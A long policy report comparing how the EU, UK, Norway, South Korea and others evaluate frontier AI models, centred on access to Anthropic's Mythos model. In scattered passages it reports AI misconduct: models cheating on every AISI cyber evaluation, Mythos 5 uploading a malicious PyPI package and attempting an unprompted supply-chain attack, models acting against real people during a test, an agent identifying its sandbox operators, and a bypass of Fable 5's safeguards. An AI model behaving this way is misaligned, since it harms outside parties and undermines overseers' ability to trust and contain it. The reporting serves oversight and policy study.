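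The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some already on sale, could find the same flaws. The order's legal basis was new. American export officials had advised three times that remote use of cloud software is not an export, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order treated remote use of a model as one. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada went to court to overturn the order.

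On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer to return abroad because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Glasswing's foreign partners. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation to ENISA had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

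ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September. Regnier announced this on the 10th and said the agency also had OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, released a week earlier. On the 9th, Anthropic had disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software.

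### The developer, its government and the regulator's reputation

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because of the risk of misuse, which is a good reason. A model that can find unknown flaws in every major operating system is as useful to a criminal as to a security team, and each additional organisation with access increases the risk of a leak. New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. The June negotiations over ENISA suggest that some of the delay was spent on security arrangements.

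Security explains why Anthropic admitted few testers, but not its choice of testers. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the project, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. It is unlikely that all of them could protect the model better than the BSI could.

Glasswing's purpose helps explain the selection. Anthropic wanted partners whose software could harm enormous numbers of people if attacked, so that they could repair it. ENISA mostly advises and coordinates, so it was never an obvious candidate. Because Glasswing was the main way to get access to Mythos, an agency that wanted to evaluate the model had to ask for an exception.

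The US government was a second, stronger gatekeeper. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that in May Washington opposed any wider release of Mythos on security grounds. That opposition cannot fully explain the EU's exclusion, because AISI, which is also foreign, had tested the model in April. Washington's order in June overrode everyone else's decisions. It made no exception for allies, so by its terms it covered British officials as well as European ones. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, complained that the government wanted to ban Britain from America's best models while exporting advanced chips to China, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

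A foreign regulator can do little about such an order. It can fine a developer for refusing access, but the developer will obey its own government first. The host government also had closer ties to the company after the dispute. Anthropic promised American evaluators expanded early access to its most capable models, technical staff to work beside them and computing power for their research. On the pessimist's argument, channels like these give a host regulator tacit knowledge that a foreign one doesn't get.

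The Decoder explains the EU's wait differently, saying Brussels had nobody who could deal with Anthropic on equal technical terms. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" by comparison, and thought Anthropic might be trying to limit the model to the best testers while avoiding leaks and bureaucracy.

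Reputation probably mattered, but two facts count against it as the main cause. The BSI is a long-established security agency, yet it got conversations instead of tests. And OpenAI offered its cyber model to the Commission in May, when the AI Office was no better known than it had been in April. Reputation also depends partly on access. AISI built its record by testing models that companies let it test, and an agency without access cannot build one, which is close to what Cohen and Levinthal called lockout.

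Companies have an incentive to avoid regulators who can punish them, but this does not seem to stop them from sharing a model with a government whose goodwill they need. The leading laboratories have favoured AISI for evaluations because it has no regulatory power, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*. A fault that the AI Office discovers could lead to a fine. But the US government had Mythos early, even though it has more power over Anthropic than Brussels does, as it showed in June.

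The evidence suggests that the wait in April and May was mainly Anthropic's choice, though Washington also had objections, and that the American order caused the delay in the second half of June. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* notes that nobody has explained why ENISA needed two more months after the order ended.

### Whether legal power shortened the wait

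EU law gave the Commission little basis to act in the spring. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. The Commission's guidelines, however, sometimes treat a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market, for example when that use is essential to a service sold in the EU. That might have supported a claim over Mythos Preview if the Office's powers had already been in force.

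In May Regnier warned that once the Commission's powers took effect in August, it would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed". Anthropic made its offer about three weeks later, and ENISA began testing within six weeks of the powers taking effect. A company that expects an order soon has a reason to agree beforehand, while it can still negotiate the terms.

Several facts suggest that the Commission's legal powers were not the main reason it got access. Anthropic offered access two months before those powers took effect, right after officials had gone to San Francisco to ask for it. When Regnier announced the access, he credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention the evaluation power in Article 92. OpenAI volunteered its models without being threatened, and it had a commercial reason to do so, since the offer made it look helpful while a rival was refusing. The Next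 Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether its pressure made any difference. Its powers probably helped slightly.

The European Commission's legal powers may have mattered more after July, partly by luck. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share an underlying model, and from 1 July Anthropic was selling Fable 5 worldwide. The Commission could then argue that the model was on the European market, whatever its name, and that its right to evaluate the model would begin in August. It could not argue this in the spring, when Anthropic was not selling Mythos Preview in any form.

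### What ENISA's access covered

Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. This matters because, as with OpenAI's tests of Astra, refusals from a version with safeguards on would reveal little about what the model can do. Testing the model with and without safeguards would show how much they reduce the danger.

On the day ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public, the agency still had no access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already released, with different safeguards, to selected users, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members to a new access tier that includes Mythos 5.1 and later models, so ENISA may have gained access to them since, if its original access came through Glasswing.

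The Next Web overstates in presenting the testing as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work, because ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Learning how well Mythos 5 finds software flaws helps ENISA defend European networks. The AI Office has to judge whether Anthropic manages biological or loss-of-control risks properly and whether its safety report is accurate, and the testing does not answer either question. The Next Web is right that nobody has explained what would follow if ENISA found a serious problem.

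### How often developers delay ordinary releases

Mythos was an extreme case, because its developer withheld it from nearly everybody. The more common worry in Europe is that strict regulation drives companies to launch late or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines this using 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

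Regulation appears to be the main cause of the delays and non-releases. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 primarily to regulation and nine to other factors, such as shortages of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the biggest regulatory obstacle, especially as applied to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or video had more trouble than text models. These attributions are tentative because they rest on public sources and companies have an interest in blaming regulators for late launches.

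British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. EU users had to wait once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could use the model through its API on the same day as Americans. The averages depend heavily on Meta, which delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

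The gap between the EU and the UK is more interesting than the averages because the two have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI attributes it to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. Regulators are slow to clarify the law at least partly because they lack competence. A regulator that understands how companies train models can tell them sooner what is allowed, so they can launch on time without any loss of protection.

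GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. The Act had little chance to do so, because its rules on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and nobody could yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026 the companies delayed no public release in either market, but they restricted several models, including Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, to selected organisations. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater obstacle to European access than European regulation is.

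### Structured access

The European Commission's main response was its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July. In it, the Commission promises a "Blueprint" by the end of 2026 for structured access, in which a developer gives selected users access to a restricted model under set conditions. The Blueprint is supposed to list who qualifies, from EU institutions to power grid operators, and what security they need. It should also get developers to warn European bodies early about planned structured access programmes, and set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access.

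This would have helped in June, when ENISA and Anthropic were working out terms that a standing agreement could have settled in advance. It would also deal with the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic knew how the company chose its partners. But the Blueprint is guidance, and the Commission states that it creates no new obligations for developers. Companies and the US government would be free to ignore it.

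The plan is stronger on skills. The Commission notes that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. It intends to set up a European evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also to build a secure platform for testing AI on security tasks, though its users will have to arrange their own access to the models. If AISI's experience is a guide, a capable testing team could do more to secure that access than a set of access criteria, but the European team will have no results to show for a year or more.

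### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories goes much further, and the AI Office is now looking at a variant of it. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, the Office announced an online workshop for January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators have roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. Unlike in Hungary's proposal, the evaluators would be outside experts, not EU officials.

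Embedded evaluators could see what ENISA's arrangement leaves out. The Office's list of possible access includes models that the company uses only internally, logs of that use, and incident records. An evaluator with such access might have told Brussels about the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI disclosed it on its blog.

To protect the evaluators' independence, the Office is asking for views on cooling-off periods and on rotating individual evaluators. Both would help, though they would mean some loss of experience. It also asks what evaluators may publish, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their findings. The scheme's value depends on these details, because if the company can veto publication, the public will see only what it was willing to release.

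Embedding evaluators also doesn't protect their access from the host government. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a European evaluator embedded in San Francisco would have lost access that evening too. An evaluator who was an American citizen might have kept access, but might then have been unable to tell Brussels what the model could do.

### A European frontier developer

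The most ambitious remedy is for Europe to build frontier models itself. In April 2026 the AI Office convened an Expert Forum on Frontier AI to discuss how. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), released in July, summarises the views of more than 100 experts. They considered computing infrastructure and the energy to run it the most urgent priorities for the next two years. They also wanted more capital for growing companies, clearer law on training data and better ways to attract and keep talent. Some favoured public support for a few high-risk projects in areas where Europe might lead.

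The group included European developers and investors, who would benefit from much of this, so its enthusiasm is unsurprising. But the experts acknowledged that weaker models are an imperfect substitute for frontier ones. They wanted Europe to secure access to foreign models in the meantime by using the leverage it already has, such as its market and its position in parts of the AI supply chain. They also recommended working with trusted partners in the same situation.

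A European developer would protect Europe against another order like the one of 12 June, at least for that company's models. It would also give the AI Office a nearby source of experienced recruits and cases to practise on. But the Commission would then have a host government's motive to go easy on a company it had helped to create. Europeans would presumably keep using American models, and attackers certainly would, so the Office would still need to test models built in California.

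## The UK AI Security Institute: expertise without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its job is to tell ministers what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards work. It has more than 100 technical staff and has tested dozens of frontier models, but it has no legal power over their developers. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can order a company to recall a model but has few people able to test one.

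### How the government hired its experts

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became a permanent institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. It grew quickly, according to progress reports on its blog. Between October 2023 and February 2024 it hired 23 researchers, recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, and began testing models before their release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco.

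The AI Security Institute (AISI) says the government gives it £66 million a year and priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years of funding at the existing rate.

AISI deals with the pay problem through a "technical talent allowance", a supplement to the civil service base salary that staff receive as ordinary pay. One advertisement for a technical post offered £65,000 to £145,000. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, offered £45,505 to £51,465 in 2026 for a two-year post that required high-level security vetting, though that job may have been more junior. AISI's top figure is far below what the leading companies pay. But a hundred people at £145,000 each would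 cost £14.5 million before pensions and payroll taxes, less than a quarter of AISI's annual budget. Most rich countries could afford that, so the rules on whom a ministry may hire, and at what salary, are probably a bigger obstacle than the money.

Britain relaxed those rules too. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Security vetting is the main restriction. The lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten, so a researcher arriving from California is not immediately eligible for every job.

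Some of the people it hired had experience that a regulator could not get from a company through an information request. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Irving left his post in 2026, Leung became vice-chair that September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and AISI gained two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. AISI released its most demanding test after these changes, which suggests that its expertise no longer depends on a few founders.

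AISI's access to models rests on agreements with developers. *Our 2025 year in review*, by Adam Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, describes the British government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with AISI. Such memoranda state intentions and are not ordinarily enforceable in court. Google DeepMind has a research partnership with AISI that covers shared data and joint publications, and Microsoft joined in May 2026 with an agreement on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Beaumont writes that AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, many before release.

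### Tests on simulated company networks

AISI's cyber tests are the clearest example of what its funding has produced. The simpler ones are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The harder ones use a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole attack, from initial access to full control.

AISI ran both kinds of test on Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos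 Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial part.

AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still improving at the cap, so a richer attacker could expect better results. But the ranges had no human defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but that the tests could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

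Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI had estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

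AISI needed harder tests and built them in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

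The simulation again had no defenders, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The models also ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the result does not show that a customer using the public version could break into a real company. But switching off the safeguards made the test informative, because refusals would have hidden what the models can do. Only the developer can supply a closed model with its safeguards off.

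AISI judged that its results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of the two Astra models' cyber capabilities. The AI Office may have to check developers' self-assessments in this way under the AI Act, and it would need similar staff or contractors to do so.

The tests go out of date quickly, though. AISI built Zero Energy only after April. It had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A test that every new model passes cannot rank them, so AISI has to keep building new ones, partly with outside help. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the security company SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges behind AISI's early research on multi-step attacks. A government can buy that part of the expertise from people who have never trained a frontier model.

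The skill to interpret the results is harder to buy. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A score may therefore overstate what a model can do, and someone has to read long records of the model's behaviour to check. AISI has written software to help with this and has released several of its tools for free. Governments, companies and academics already use one of them, Inspect, to run evaluations.

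### Safeguards and open-weight models

AISI also tests whether companies' protections work. In 2025 its joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities that the companies could then fix, including new universal jailbreaks (ways around a model's refusals that work on many different requests). This testing is much closer to an established regulator's routine casework than anything the AI Office has yet done with a model. AISI's staff learn from each round how a particular company builds its defences and which ones tend to fail.

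AISI needs no company's consent to test open-weight models. When it compared several of them with closed models, it found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will reproduce the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Even so, the comparison gives ministers a rough idea of how long they have before a dangerous capability becomes available to anyone. A government without agreements with developers could do the same work.

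### The incident in AISI's own tests

Testing dangerous models carries its own risks. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, explains that staff had set models a security challenge 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

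AISI had therefore made much the same mistake as the companies it tests, despite having a hundred specialists. It had some warning, since in March it had published a benchmark of whether AI agents can break out of their test environments, and in April an agent in one of its own sandboxes had identified AISI by name and worked out who was operating it. In October AISI described changes to its security and acknowledged that work remained. It also published an analysis of why Mythos 5, one of the models involved, had attempted a software supply-chain attack without being instructed to.

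This risk would not appear in a budget for salaries and computing. A government that wants to test models properly needs engineers who can contain them, because a serious accident in a government laboratory could harm the public and damage the trust that AISI's access depends on. Reading documents, as the AI Office mostly does, carries no such risk. The incident also shows that AISI had Mythos 5 in July, weeks before ENISA, so the American order in June did not delay AISI for long.

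### No power to compel, block or fine

AISI cannot demand a model, a document or an interview. If it found a model too dangerous to release, it could tell the company and the prime minister, but neither AISI nor the prime minister could lawfully stop the launch on the basis of that finding. Bach and Newman's formula would give Britain no regulatory capacity over frontier AI, because a zero for sanctioning authority cancels every other factor. That seems too harsh, since companies do fix the faults AISI reports to them. The formula fits better where a fix would be expensive or would delay a release, because the company's interest then conflicts with the public's.

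The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but ministers then put off the bill more than once. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, set out his plans for AI safety to a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026, and the accompanying announcement did not promise such a bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The only bill the announcement promised, on cyber security and resilience, will require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It applies to the organisations that suffer attacks and would give AISI no new right to examine the models that attackers use.

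The government is putting more weight on international agreement. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. His principles include prompt reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts, who might work inside the laboratories. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting. If developers adopt them, AISI will have influenced companies everywhere without a British law, but it will have no power to make them do so.

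AISI has the prime minister's attention. Burnham's statement drew on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), sent the day before. In a passage reproduced in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), de Zoete and Burnikell warned, while stressing their uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Few ministers anywhere get such advice from officials who have tested the models themselves. That advice has so far led to a cabinet committee, more money and a diplomatic initiative.

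### Whether access by consent affects what AISI publishes

An institute that depends on companies for access has a reason to keep them happy. It might choose tests they like, or delay or soften bad news. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

Some of the evidence supports the worry. The companies AISI examines are also its research partners, and they have signed memoranda with a government that presumably wants other things from them. Developers decide whether to provide a version without safeguards, so a reluctant company could be missing from a comparison. All three models in the December results came from OpenAI, though this may only reflect the order in which the work was done, and AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. Byrne, an MP whose committee had just reported on AI safety,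 told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its use of AI in safety work. He did not name the evaluator, but any body that tests by agreement could face the same pressure.

However, AISI regularly publishes research that companies would prefer it did not. In September 2026 it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Its October analysis examined misconduct by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and earlier in the year it published research on defeating the strongest available safeguards. AISI does not appear to have lost access as a result. OpenAI supplied GPT-6.2 Astra for Zero Energy after the September report.

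Beaumont says developers keep working with AISI because its evaluations are rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real-world risk. This is plausible, since a company gets expert testing and early warning of faults. But it doesn't show that AISI would publish a finding that might end the cooperation. The unflattering reports on Astra and Mythos 5 all appeared after those models were in use. They are good evidence that AISI is honest about released models, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if it found a serious fault days before a launch.

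A legal right of access would remove most of this doubt. It might also bring lawyers into conversations where engineers now talk freely, and AISI would then lose some of the informal knowledge that makes it useful. A modest law could limit that loss by guaranteeing access and the freedom to publish, while leaving fines and recalls to another body.

### Google DeepMind and the London labour market

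Britain is a borderline case of a country without a frontier developer. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, was founded in London and is still based there, but Google has owned it since 2014. Britain can regulate its offices and employ its former staff, but an American company under American law ultimately makes the decisions about releasing its models.

An order to Google like the one Anthropic received in June could cut off many of the people in London from models they had helped to build. A British minister said in October, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas" (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). In its ability to control developers, Britain is closer to the EU than to the United States.

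AISI is in a much better position to hire. Its early leaders came partly from Google DeepMind and Oxford, and London researchers can join without relocating. This probably helps explain why AISI grew much faster than the AI Office, and it fits the pessimist's claim that knowledge spreads through people who live near the developers. But nobody has published figures on where AISI's staff worked before, so the size of the effect is unknown. Pay, open recruitment and the prospect of working on unreleased models must also have mattered, since the staff who left the AI Office for AISI did not come from the London market.

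A jurisdiction without such a pool could copy several parts of the British approach quite cheaply. It could pay specialists a supplement, drop nationality rules for technical posts, hire a contractor to build test ranges, use AISI's free software and begin with open-weight models. It would find it harder to recruit its first few senior researchers, who attract and train the others. It may also lack an equivalent of the NCSC, and it would be negotiating with companies that already have an established tester in London. The EU has enough universities and AI companies to overcome these difficulties if it changes its hiring rules, but a country of five million people would have more trouble.

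Such a country might prefer to borrow AISI's expertise, and Burnham offered on 30 November to open it to other governments. The country would still need staff who could judge the results, and it would depend on an institute that can test closed models only with their developers' consent.

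## Countries that import both the models and the rules

Norway, with about 5.6 million people, has no frontier AI developer and no vote on the EU AI Act, which it plans to apply. Iceland and Liechtenstein, which also belong to the European Economic Area but not to the EU, are in the same position. Governments outside Europe are freer to write their own AI laws, but very few have placed binding duties on the companies that build the models.

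### How EU law reaches Norway

An EU law that affects the single market does not apply in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway until a joint committee of the three countries and the EU adds it to the EEA Agreement, according to Regjeringen.no's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June*. The three governments can comment on proposals while the EU is still drafting them, as they recently did on medicines and space. The committee handles hundreds of acts a year, many of them routine, such as limits on cadmium in food. In April 2026, 595 acts were waiting, according to a progress report by the EEA Joint Committee (2026). Talks on a 2003 regulation on genetically modified food are still open. The three countries can therefore delay a law and negotiate adaptations to it, but they have little influence over its substance.

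The Commission did not originally mark the AI Act as relevant to the EEA. In autumn 2023, a Norwegian working group concluded that it was, apart from areas such as police cooperation that the EEA Agreement does not cover. According to a December 2024 government note reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, Norway must incorporate the regulation as it stands, with only the adaptations that the joint committee agrees. The Storting, Norway's parliament, must consent because the Act changes Norwegian law and costs money.

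The Act is most awkward to adapt where it covers foreign models. It gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise them, so Norway would be handing that power to a body it does not belong to. In other fields, the EFTA Surveillance Authority, the three countries' counterpart to the Commission, takes the formal decisions. It could do the same here, but it would have to build its own team of model testers or, more plausibly, rely on the AI Office's work.

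Norway's government published a draft AI Act in June 2025, planning for it to take effect in late summer 2026. It missed that date and now hopes to put a bill to the Storting in spring 2027, depending on the EEA negotiations, according to *The EU AI Act*, a guide for asset managers by the law firm BAHR. On 30 October 2026 the government opened another consultation, on amendments that had applied in the EU since July. The EU had postponed some requirements, which *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige 2026) attributes partly to late technical standards and guidance.

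On 12 November the Act was still not part of the EEA Agreement, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The EU's new duties to label AI-generated content therefore do not apply in Norway, though Norwegian companies must follow them for systems used in the EU. Karianne Tung, then the minister responsible, pointed out in Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) that privacy, criminal and copyright law still apply to AI. Those laws cover many uses of AI, but none of them requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

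Norway is preparing to supervise products more than models. The draft law would make Nkom, the communications authority, the coordinating supervisor, according to SVW's *Norway's new AI Act*. The government has also set up KI-Norge, which Regjeringen.no's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* describes as a national arena for innovative and responsible use of AI. Neither body would examine frontier models. The ministry expects the Commission's procedures for evaluating models to have little effect on Norway, because few or no Norwegian companies provide such models. The ministry is right about the costs of compliance, but it overlooks Norwegians who use foreign models or could be harmed by their misuse.

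The Norwegian government seems to have recognised that it needs its own advice. On 13 November it appointed a fast-working expert group to assess what AI means for Norway's basic security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026). The EEA Agreement does not cover security policy, so Norway cannot simply adopt the EU's answer to that question.

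### What twenty governments have written

Most governments without a frontier developer have more freedom than Norway, and Schwab and colleagues examined how they have used it. Their sample covers the EU, France, Germany, the UK, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Australia. They chose these jurisdictions for regional spread, influence and languages they could read, so the results do not represent the whole world.

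Five researchers searched official texts in June and July 2026 for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They generally counted each relevant section of a document as one provision. When a full search found nothing, they recorded an absence. Anthropic's Claude helped extract most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

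Schwab and colleagues found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of them, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The EU scores high partly because the study took much of its framework from the AI Act, but that does not explain why so much of the material elsewhere is only guidance or strategy.

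Schwab and colleagues also identified 144 public bodies with some role in governing these models, and about four in five existed before they received their AI mandate. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a bank supervisor, for example, already has powers over banks, a working relationship with them and years of experience with their failures. In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's AI guidance is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. The figure does not show whether these bodies know anything about frontier models, because the researchers recorded legal mandates and not staff or skills.

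Testing is the weakest area for a regulator concerned with frontier models. Six of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification are in binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and in most cases the text names a type of test without saying what counts as passing. Only two provisions, one in the EU's Code of Practice and one in AISI's published approach, call for tests of how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the central question for biological misuse.

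In their abstract, Schwab and colleagues state that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding duty to evaluate on a model developer. Their detailed findings, however, count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as such a duty. The number outside the EU is therefore one at most. The other governments rely on different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Main examples | Who does the testing | What can follow a bad result |
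|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on the developer | EU | The developer, with AI Office powers to check | Orders, fines or recall |
| Government testing by agreement | UK, Japan, Canada | Mainly a public institute | Advice and publication, but no order to the developer |
| Published methods | Singapore, India | Anyone who chooses to use them | Usually nothing |
| Existing authority over users | Australia, UAE | Agencies and supervised companies | Action by a purchaser or supervisor |

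Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, but only the AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK is therefore typical in separating expertise from power, though AISI has far more expertise than most of these bodies.

### South Korea: a statute and a domestic industry

South Korea is the only country in the sample, apart from the EU's members, with binding economy-wide duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. These duties cover risk management and assessment. The Framework Act dates from January 2025, and a decree adding the detail followed a year later. To fall in the strictest class, a model must have been trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and must also meet tests of technical advancement and severity. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk under EU rules but would fall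 outside South Korea's strictest class.

Only foreign models can fall into this class for now, because no Korean company had trained one that large by the summer. The government may have set the threshold there because it judged smaller models less dangerous or because it wanted to spare Korean companies, and the text of the decree does not show which. Either way, officials will gain their experience of applying the strictest rules from foreign models, although they can recruit from Korea's own AI industry.

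South Korea's substantial AI industry ought to help its regulators. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) argues that public computing capacity, domestic chip companies and an experienced technical workforce affect what a state can inspect, though none of these determines whether its regulation is good. South Korea has more of them than Norway or Kenya. Yet its Act is vaguer than the EU's about which risks to assess. It refers to critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability, alongside risks in general, but does not name loss of control or help with biological weapons.

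South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT would check compliance with the AI Basic Act. As passed, the Act requires larger foreign companies to appoint a representative in Korea, whom the ministry can contact, but it caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000. A company the size of Google could treat that as a minor expense. Korea's safety institute can give technical advice but has no enforcement powers.

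Korea's rules on incident reporting are weaker still. The Act and its decree create no channel for reporting incidents, and the only Korean provision that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Those guidelines ask companies to report an incident that *may* occur, which is more demanding than the EU's approach to near misses. A draft notice covering operators of the largest models was out for consultation in the summer and may fill part of the gap.

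### Kenya: strict duties in a draft bill

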